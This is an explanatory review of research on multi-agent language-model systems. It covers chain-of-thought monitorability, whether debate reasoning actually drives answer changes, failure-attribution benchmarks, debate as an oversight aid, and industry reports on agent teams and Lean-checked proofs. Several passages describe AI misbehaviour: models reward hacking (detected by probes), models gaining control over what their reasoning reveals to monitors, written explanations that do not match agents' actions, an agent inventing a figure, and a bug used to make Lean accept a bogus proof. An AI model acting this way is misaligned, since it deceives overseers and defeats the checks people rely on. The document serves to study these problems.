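OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures of how much a chain of thought can reveal: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder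 to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Another option is to examine the model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it while the model is running. These probes are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, so they could reveal a shortcut that the model's text never mentions. But they detect only reward hacking and do not list the reasons for an answer.

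### Forcing an early answer

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether the reasoning an agent writes during a debate is what changes its answer. They gave 2,400 questions to teams of three copies of the same model, and repeated the test with three small open models. A third of the questions concerned knowledge and reasoning, a third moral and political judgement, and a third safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. The agents answered separately and then debated for three rounds. In a control called reflection, they revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the other agents' answers.

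Suppose an agent first chooses A, reads two replies that favour B, writes several paragraphs and ends with B. The researchers returned to the point where the agent had read the replies but written nothing, and added the opening words of a final answer so that the model had to choose immediately. If its most likely choice was already B, it did not need the paragraphs to switch from A.

They applied this test to changed answers on questions with fixed options. The table shows how often the forced answer matched the one the agent eventually gave.

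| Model | After reading peers (%) | Reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

So in about half to two thirds of the changes made in debate, the agent's written explanation followed a choice the model would already have made. The gap between the two conditions was similar on questions where answers changed in both (41, 16 and 36 percentage points).

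The agent may have thought about its early choice, since it had just read its peers' arguments and a good argument can settle a question at once. Changes during reflection are also harder to predict because some come from randomness in the model's output, whereas a peer's reply contains a particular answer.

Batra and colleagues ran two further checks on Qwen. When they inserted neutral sentences before forcing the answer, the gap between debate and reflection in the share of matches remained at 47 points. When they inserted the model's reasoning about a different question, the gap shrank from 43 to under 5 points, and they conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect. However, most of the narrowing came from reflection, the control, where the share of matches rose from about 22 to 48 per cent, while in debate it fell from about 65 to 53 per cent. The unrelated reasoning may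 have made the model more likely to abandon its old answer, which is enough to produce a match when a question has only two options.

### Removing parts of a message

In the gem-counting debate by Du and colleagues, the transcript could not show whether one agent followed the other's arithmetic or copied its total. To test this kind of question, Batra and colleagues removed parts of the messages an agent received from its peers and measured the change in the odds that it would choose their answer over its own.

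With Qwen, complete messages multiplied these odds by about 7, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The answers alone multiplied them by 1.8, and the reasoning without the final-answer line by 3.7. On that scale, reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the sum of the two separate effects with Qwen and 60 per cent with Gemma. Some of the reasoning's share may still come from the answer, because an argument can make its conclusion obvious without the final line.

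The researchers also changed how the prompt described a message's source without changing the message. In one test, they presented a peer's reply as the agent's own earlier reply. In another, they described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds in favour of the message's answer.

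| Change in the prompt | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply presented as the agent's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Strong record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Moving a reply to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Someone who reads only the agents' messages would miss the influence of these descriptions, because they are in the prompts. A useful transcript therefore has to include the full prompts.

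The study also gives two reasons to interpret a model's internal activity with care. First, a model can represent information without making much use of it. A classifier could tell from Qwen's internal activity whether the prompt described a peer as a professor (AUROC 0.85), although the description hardly affected Qwen's answers. Second, a probe can look accurate without measuring the concept it is named after. In another test, even probes trained on shuffled labels could sometimes separate moral questions from factual ones almost perfectly, because the model's activity during a debate depends heavily on the topic.

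Interventions on the model itself also have limits. Attention lets a model draw on earlier parts of its text. Blocking attention to the peers' messages eliminated their influence in Llama and Gemma, but about a fifth remained in Qwen, because most of its layers carry information forward by a different route that the block did not affect.

### Several explanations for one opinion

When a debate ends in agreement, the transcript contains several explanations for the same answer, which may look like several pieces of evidence. In tests by Batra and colleagues, unanimous mistakes were more common after debate than after reflection. All three Qwen agents gave the same wrong answer on 9.8 per cent of questions after debate and 6.6 per cent after reflection. The figures for Llama were 19.2 and 11.8 per cent, and Gemma's rate was 3.6 percentage points higher after debate.

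Debate was only slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by 1.2 points with Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points with Llama, and the Llama gain could be chance. Batra and colleagues describe this vote as matched in computation, but it counted only three answers, while the debate produced twelve. Debate's gains over reflection were inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma.

They also ran twelve-round debates on 600 of the questions. When the agents' first answers differed, the three agents ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. The second and third agents' final answers therefore added almost no evidence to the first one's. This does not by itself mean that the debates went badly, because agents that all moved to the right answer would also become less independent.

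Teams that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous in three rounds adopted the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. With Qwen, this share was 76 per cent whether the final answer was right or wrong. A minority's change of answer is therefore a poor indicator of whether the team reached the right one.

The three models have only about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the study used one form of debate. Larger models might depend on their written reasoning more or less often.

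### Disagreement that changes few answers

A transcript can also contain a lively argument that has almost no effect on the agents' answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied teams of two or three agents on 50 survey questions about political and social opinions. The teams used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models with downloadable weights. In each turn, an agent replied to a peer, rated its agreement with that peer and gave its current answer to the survey question.

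The tone of the instructions strongly affected the replies. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the team, while agents told to test every position did so in 10 to 19 per cent. A judge model that saw neither the ratings nor the instructions chose the same level of agreement as the agents had for 82 to 92 per cent of the replies, so the difference was also visible in the text.

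The agents' answers were much more stable. Depending on the team, agents ended with the option they started with in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons.

In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra, which had instructions to be critical, challenged two of Inkling's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the criticism and gave better reasons, but kept its answer.

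Qian also secretly instructed some agents in the mixed teams to oppose a peer's main conclusion. The peer disagreed in turn in 76 per cent of replies, up from 26 per cent, but changed its answer in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the instruction. The forced objection lowered Qwen's support for its earlier written position from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but barely changed Inkling's.

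A clear concession was a better sign that an agent would change its answer. When an agent strongly agreed with a peer that had just objected to its position, it switched answers in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the team. However, only 55 of the turns Qian examined contained such a concession.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so an agent that keeps its first choice has not failed to learn. Agents that begin in agreement also have little reason to switch. But the type of question cannot fully explain why the answers were stable, because in Batra and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-9B, debate increased unanimity most on moral trade-offs and public policy, by 37 and 34 points.

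One possible reason for the difference is that Qian's agents wrote out a position before the debate. Before Qwen3.8-27B had answered, it assigned an average probability of 46 per cent to the option it would choose. Just before its first reply in the debate, when its initial answer was in the prompt, it assigned 93 per cent. Qian attributes this rise to the model having stated an answer. Batra and colleagues also found that agents gave more weight to text presented as their own. An agent's earlier answer may therefore influence its final one more than anything its peers write.

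### When reasons do not match actions

Researchers can also check transcripts against what agents do. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play poker against one another and against simple programs. Before each move, an agent wrote its reasons and its chosen action. It also kept scores for each opponent on traits such as aggressiveness. A rule-based program and several language models then compared the reasons with the action and the state of the game.

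Before the shared cards appeared, most explanations fitted the action and the game. Afterwards, many more contradicted the facts, gave implausible reasons or left out relevant beliefs, and the share of flawed explanations stayed high through all the later stages. Some of this increase may reflect judging errors, because the language models that judged the explanations also became less reliable in these stages.

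These checks can expose a false explanation but cannot prove that an explanation is faithful, because an agent might cite the odds correctly even if they played no part in its choice. To test whether the profiles influenced play, Wang and colleagues changed one trait in an opponent's profile and kept everything else the same. The agent's action changed in about a quarter of cases, mostly in the expected direction. This shows that the profiles helped determine the agent's actions, which could not have been established just by reading them.

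The courtroom transcripts of Chun and colleagues have not had a comparable test. The judge in their system records a forecast after the opening statements, after the rebuttals and at the end, so a reader can see when the forecast changed. Chun and colleagues write that experts can trace exactly how demographic features and criminal history influenced it, although they also call the transcripts plausible rather than faithful. A transcript may show the judge weighing a strong family background against a history of drug use, but to learn whether either fact affected the forecast, someone would have to change that fact in the case file and rerun the trial.

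A full explanation also isn't evidence of a good forecast. The most accurate model in the courtroom was right in 76 per cent of cases, while always predicting no rearrest would have been right for 72 per cent of the people in the dataset.

### What the record settles and what needs another run

If agents communicate only through logged text, the transcript contains everything that passed between them. It can show who first proposed the final answer, who had read that proposal by a given point, and which agents received a particular document. An agent that never received the document, or a message based on it, cannot have taken its answer from there. Ruling out a source this way is harder when a single model has everything in one context. A team's answer is therefore easier to trace, but the computation inside each agent is as hidden as it is in a single model.

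Testing whether a message changed the answer requires rerunning the exchange without it. Replacing the message with neutral text of similar length, as Batra and colleagues and Qian each did in some tests, separates the effect of losing its content from the effect of shortening the prompt. Every later message must also be regenerated, because other agents may have repeated the point. Both versions need several runs because outputs vary.

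If a team reaches its answer in 18 of 20 runs with a message and in 7 of 20 without it, the message clearly made a difference. If the team still reaches that answer in 17 of 20 runs without the message, the message may have had no effect, or another agent may have made the same point. Removing both the message and the other agent's version of it would help distinguish these possibilities.

This takes a lot of compute. In a debate with three agents and three rounds of revision, nine messages reach other agents, so testing each one 20 times takes 180 partial reruns. That may be worthwhile after a serious failure, but hardly for every answer. Researchers can test a single model in a similar way by cutting or editing its chain of thought, but a team's separate messages make it easier to choose where to cut.

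## Whether readers can find errors from the record

Rerunning an exchange many times takes a lot of compute, so people who want to know why a team failed usually start by reading its log. The log is useful if they can find the mistake in it, even if it doesn't show exactly what changed each agent's answer. Someone reading a debate to decide whether to accept an answer has a similar task. Both kinds of reader can be confident but wrong, so their confidence and accuracy have to be measured separately.

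### Fourteen kinds of failure

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues read logs from several popular multi-agent systems and sorted the faults they found in failed runs into 14 failure modes. They called this the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions; disobeying the role's instructions; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
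| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Three annotators independently labelled 15 logs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had already refined the definitions together, so newcomers might agree less. The kappa also measures agreement on the kinds of failure in a log, not on which step caused the bad result.

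The taxonomy helped Cemri and colleagues improve ChatDev, a team of models that imitates a software company, but the team still failed most of a set of programming tasks. Rewriting its role instructions raised its success rate from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent, and rearranging its workflow raised the rate to 40.6 per cent.

A fault that appears in the log of a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to both failed and successful runs. The rate of incorrect checking differed most between the two groups. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent, so half of the successful runs contained a fault that a reader might easily have blamed if they had failed.

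Failure modes also depend on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents with private contexts have no shared history to lose, but they can fail in new ways, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

### Naming the agent and the step

A developer who wants to repair a team also needs to know where the fault occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. Microsoft researchers designed the other by hand. It is a team of five agents called Magentic-One, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

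For each failure, three experts looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, partly because they had to visit websites the agents had used. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels, and they settled these cases by discussion. The experts did not rerun the systems, so the labels are careful judgements about what would have happened.

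Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over tests in which GPT-4o was given the right answer to the original task and tests in which it was not.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
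|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

The paper's best overall results, 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for finding the step, come from different methods. GPT-4o was clearly better than chance at naming the agent when it saw the whole log, but hardly better than chance at finding the step. In the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, it almost never found the step.

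An approximate location can still save a reader time. When GPT-4o was given the whole of a long log at once, its answer was within five steps of the decisive error in 43 per cent of cases. All three methods also identified the agent that most often made the decisive error across Magentic-One's logs. A developer could use that result to choose which agent to improve first, even without trusting the diagnosis of any one failure.

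Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because faults may tend to occur at particular points in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares each method with simple rules such as always blaming the first, middle or last step. If a method finds the right step 30 per cent of the time and the best simple rule finds it 25 per cent of the time, reading the log has added only 5 percentage points.

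### What newer models find

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on part of Who&When. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
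| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

These models are far better than GPT-4o at finding the step, but the best of them still missed it in nearly half of the short logs and about three fifths of the long ones. Judging from the percentages, there were only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more of them than Opus 5 did.

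Other tests gave similar results. The best method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found 49.2 per cent of the decisive steps in the short logs, with GPT-5 as the judge. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45 per cent of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in 45 to 50 per cent over repeated tests. *CatchBench* showed the judges at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

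Training a model to identify the faulty agent and step can help. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6 per cent accuracy for the agent and 63.9 per cent for the step, though on a different benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models have more information about the failing step than their answers show. A simple classifier applied to the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, found the failing step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs. The same model, when given the best prompt, found it in only 14.3 per cent. However, only the classifier was trained on labelled failures, so part of its advantage may come from learning where failures usually occur.

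### Whether separate roles make blame easier to assign

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing inputs make at least 21 per cent of the benchmark's failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures and complete records of the agents' inputs, outputs, tools and settings.

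An agent that could search the log identified the responsible component in 66 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 30 per cent when it had the complete record and the right answer to the task. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54 per cent for the component and 17 per cent for the step. Letting the agent rerun parts of a failed task raised step accuracy by only 3 points. Users rarely have the right answer, and without it the agent found the step in 26 per cent of cases from the complete record.

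TraceElephant also allows a rough comparison between teams and a single agent. Two of its three systems, Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, are teams. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that repairs software, and TraceElephant treats its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components.

| System | Responsible component found (%) | Decisive step found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (team) | 67.1 | 30.6 |
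| Magentic-One (team) | 67.0 | 30.8 |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 63.6 | 29.6 |

Separate agents gave almost no advantage here, but the single agent had different tasks, so this is not a controlled test. In a better test, a team and a single agent would attempt the same tasks, and the same readers would look for comparable mistakes planted in both records.

The design of a team can also make some faults especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, accuracy in finding the decisive error was 52 per cent when it came in the last third of a run, but only 8 per cent when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may not cause visible trouble until much later. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors came early, when they were hardest to find from the log.

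Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gave three models fixed roles and recorded an answer at every stage. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic gave the final answer. A program then compared all three answers with the answer key. It attributed the error to the critic if the executor was right and the critic wrong, to the executor if the planner was right and both later stages were wrong, and to the planner if the planner and executor were both wrong and the critic did not correct them.

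The program can easily attribute errors this way, but it needs the answer key, and Barrak did not test whether a person could find the fault without it. The rule also favours Barrak's conclusion that most failures begin with the planner, because it attributes the error to the planner even when a question is so hard that all three models would have got it wrong alone. Running the executor without the plan would show whether the plan caused its error.

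The records showed differences between the models. As planner, GPT-4o got 40.5 per cent of the AGIEval exam questions wrong, compared with 7.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As executor, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 10.0 per cent of answers and changed 0.25 per cent from right to wrong. These appear to be shares of all answers, so an agent's correction rate will be low if it follows a planner that makes few errors. Barrak's structured pipelines often did better than simpler ones, but three copies of Gemini did at most about 1 point better than a single copy.

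Even when agents have clear roles, readers can disagree about which one is to blame for a failure. Suppose a researcher agent invents a figure at step 4 and a verifier approves it at step 6. Zhang and colleagues' definition places the decisive error at step 4, because correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose step 6, because the verifier was responsible for catching the mistake and the team could still have recovered. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that repeated answers from one model can reflect the range of views among human experts. Low scores on a benchmark that accepts only one step may therefore be partly due to reasonable diagnoses being counted as wrong.

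Even with an agreed definition, experts find it easier to judge which component was at fault than which step. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to kappa.

### Judging an answer after a debate

In debates meant to help a judge, the agents usually argue for fixed answers and the judge decides. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers to questions about stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, the arguments and quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

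Judges also did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Michael and colleagues had measured this difference in 2023, using human debaters and stories hidden from the judges. Their human judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debates and 74 per cent with one adviser. The setup gives debate an advantage, because when the single adviser is assigned the wrong answer, nobody argues for the right one.

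Kenton and colleagues extended the tests in 2024 to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, using only models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, and this held for every kind of task. Debate also beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

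Hidden information explains much of this difference. A debater who quotes a story the judge hasn't seen gives the judge new evidence, and the check on quotations prevents some lies. If the judge already has all the evidence, a debate can help only with the reasoning, and it lowers accuracy if persuasive arguments mislead the judge more often than they correct a mistake. Debate among the judges can also lower accuracy, as it did with Llama 3.1 8B in one of the tests by Hu, Tan and colleagues.

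Some later work has been more favourable. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People's judgements were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after consulting a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Participants could have strong opinions of their own, so the benefit of debate did not come only from revealing a text hidden from them.

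Recchia and colleagues, also in 2025, found less benefit from simple arguments. They told people that a model was usually right, but not always. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not raise overall accuracy. In a second experiment, people searched the web and became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. If the researchers had measured only confidence, this would have looked like an improvement.

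Criticism can also help a human judge by pointing to a possible fault that the judge can check. In 2024, OpenAI found that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs in code as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. Readers can often check a claim about code directly, but this is harder with a moral judgement or a forecast.

### Flaws that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to flawed reasoning. Each of 800 participants read a model's judgement on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The accompanying reasoning was either sound, or it left out an important step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail. Participants reported whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the judgement and whether they would trust the system with similar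 judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Something left out | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest errors to notice. Some of the 39.4 per cent of people who reported them may have been guessing, since 15.5 per cent also reported an error in sound reasoning. Some who didn't report them may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to mention.

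People who missed an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who reported an error gave it 1.99. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), and people who agreed with a judgement were somewhat less likely to report an error (r = −0.29). The second correlation does not prove that agreement made people careless, because noticing an error can also lead someone to disagree.

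The tone of the reasoning affected how often participants reported errors but barely changed their agreement or trust. They reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cases when the text was hesitant, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 40.5 per cent when it was confident. These averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. But its effect was largest for omissions, which participants already tended to miss.

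The same weakness could affect readers of a team's log. A weaker agent that summarizes a document for a stronger one may leave out a warning sign, as happened in Wang and Mannby's tests. The summary contains no contradiction, so the reader may find the omission only by opening the original document. But Park and colleagues tested single chains of reasoning, so they did not measure whether another agent's objections would help people notice what was missing.

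Omissions are also hard for models to detect. Six models given the same reasoning by Park and colleagues detected 30 to 68 per cent of omissions and 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions. The detection rate for omissions depended heavily on the wording of the request. A general request to find errors detected 31 per cent. Describing the possible kinds of error raised this to 79 per cent, while the share of sound chains of reasoning flagged stayed at 20 per cent. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90 per cent, but the model then flagged half of the sound chains.

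## Reports from systems in use

Companies that build or use teams of agents have published accounts of how these teams work, what they cost and where they fail. The jobs are often larger and messier than benchmark tasks, and real users judge many of the results. But companies rarely run a single agent on the same jobs with the same resources, so even when a team succeeds, readers usually can't tell whether a single agent would have done as well.

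### Anthropic's research system

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes the team of agents behind Research, a feature of the chatbot Claude. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then gives separate questions to subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether to search further. When the search is done, another agent matches the claims in the report to passages in the sources, which makes the claims easier to trace.

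On an internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. The figure appears to be relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 19 per cent or from 50 to 95. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

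The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic writes that teams work mainly because they help "spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance.

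The 80 per cent figure describes how closely performance followed token use on BrowseComp, which is a different test, so it does not mean that tokens produced 80 per cent of the team's gain. To separate the effect of the team from that of its budget, Anthropic would have to give Opus 4 alone nearly four times its usual tokens, perhaps for several fresh searches. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps, their best team design did only 9.2 per cent better on web research, although their questions also differed from Anthropic's.

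Speed was another reason for the design. Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, which quotes the account at length, highlights the claim that running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and sometimes the agents distracted one another with updates. The agents also chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. Human testers noticed this preference, which extra agents with the same preference might not have questioned.

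### Cognition's objection

Cognition makes Devin, a software engineering agent. In 2025 its co-founder Walden Yan published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". As *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, Yan argued that reliability depends mostly on what each agent knows, and that agents should share their full histories instead of short messages.

jxnl (2025), in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, reports Yan's example of two agents that build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. One makes a background that looks like a Mario game, and the other makes a bird in a different style. Both have followed their instructions, but each has made choices that the other couldn't see. Sharing the earlier history does not fully solve this problem, because agents that work at the same time keep making new choices. Yan preferred one line of work, with a specially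 trained model to condense the history when it grew too long. Subagents could still search files and report back, since reading does not commit the project to anything.

Anthropic's position was closer to this than the titles suggest. In its account of the research system, Anthropic also wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time.

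Ten months after the essay, Yan wrote on Cognition's website that a narrower class of teams now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". One agent changes the code, and others review it or give advice. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Yan's later article, describes a fast, cheap model that could call a stronger one for help. The first version disappointed Cognition because the weaker model was bad at choosing when to request help and what to request help with. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, with each handling the kinds of work it did best. Park, Im and Kwon avoided the timing problem by not letting the agent decide when to call their selective critic.

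Cognition now also lets agents write in parallel on large jobs. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that divides a job among several Devin agents, each working and running tests on its own virtual machine. The coordinator resolves conflicts and combines the results. According to ZenML, Cognition considers free negotiation among large groups of agents "mostly a distraction".

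Anthropic now also recommends teams only for some tasks. gu-log, a blog that summarises the company's guide to multi-agent systems, lists three situations in which a team does better than one agent: when irrelevant material would fill a single agent's context, when the work can run in parallel, and when the work needs specialists.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

The largest teams have worked on mathematics, where a program can check the final result. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so it rejects an invalid step even if thousands of agents agree on it.

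In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, or "blow up". TechSpot reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced a formal proof in Lean. That is up to about 100 years of work by one agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars" and says that OpenAI used an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians are confident in the result because Lean checked the proof. Agreement among the agents would have been much weaker evidence.

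A checker also makes large numbers of attempts useful even if the agents never communicate. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a valid proof. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 attempts have an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one valid proof, which the checker will identify. OpenAI's agents may have needed one another's partial results, but the group's success does not show how much their communication added.

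Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents worked together to translate a proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days, writing about six billion tokens. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had already accepted the proof, so the agents' task was to fill in every step in a form that a computer could check.

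The first attempts failed. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph of theorem statements from which agents could choose their next task. This is the project's closest thing to a comparison, and it suggests that organisation mattered as well as the number of agents. But the platform also made Lean run faster and earlier results easier to find, so the graph may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic does not report how one agent with the same model, token budget and checker would have done.

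### What the proof checker leaves to others

Lean can reject a bad proof, but the rejection doesn't show whether the statement is false, so an agent could spend days trying to prove something untrue. In the Fermat project, other agents usually reviewed each statement before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one reviewer approved on the last morning. Before any agent wrote a proof, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. The critics mainly saved work, since Lean would have kept a false proof out of the result anyway.

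According to the document, reviews caught several false statements early, but it gives no rate of missed errors or false alarms. Readers cannot estimate either rate from the published excerpts because Claude chose most of them.

People also have to make sure that Lean has checked the right thing. Prove2Me checked each theorem separately, assuming the results that the theorem depended on. After the last theorem passed, the team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and an independent version of Lean's core also accepted the proof.

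Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why such care is necessary. The security company found that Lean could give two different results for the same operation on a piece of text. It used that contradiction to write a bogus proof of the theorem in a few lines, which Lean's ordinary display marked as correct. The bug was outside Lean's core, and a list of the proof's assumptions revealed an extra axiom, which assumes that the compiled code is correct. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not depend on this bug.

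The proof is also reliable but explains little. A reader can trace which theorem depends on which, but the published files have no comments. Anthropic removed the agents' notes because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Claude itself judged the proof "not readable as mathematics".

Anthropic used agents as critics differently in its work on the Riemann zeta function. It reports that Claude had subagents review the proofs of a new result, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Claude still recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined it, and Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version of the proof, so the result rests on much more than the subagents' approval.

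### Code review

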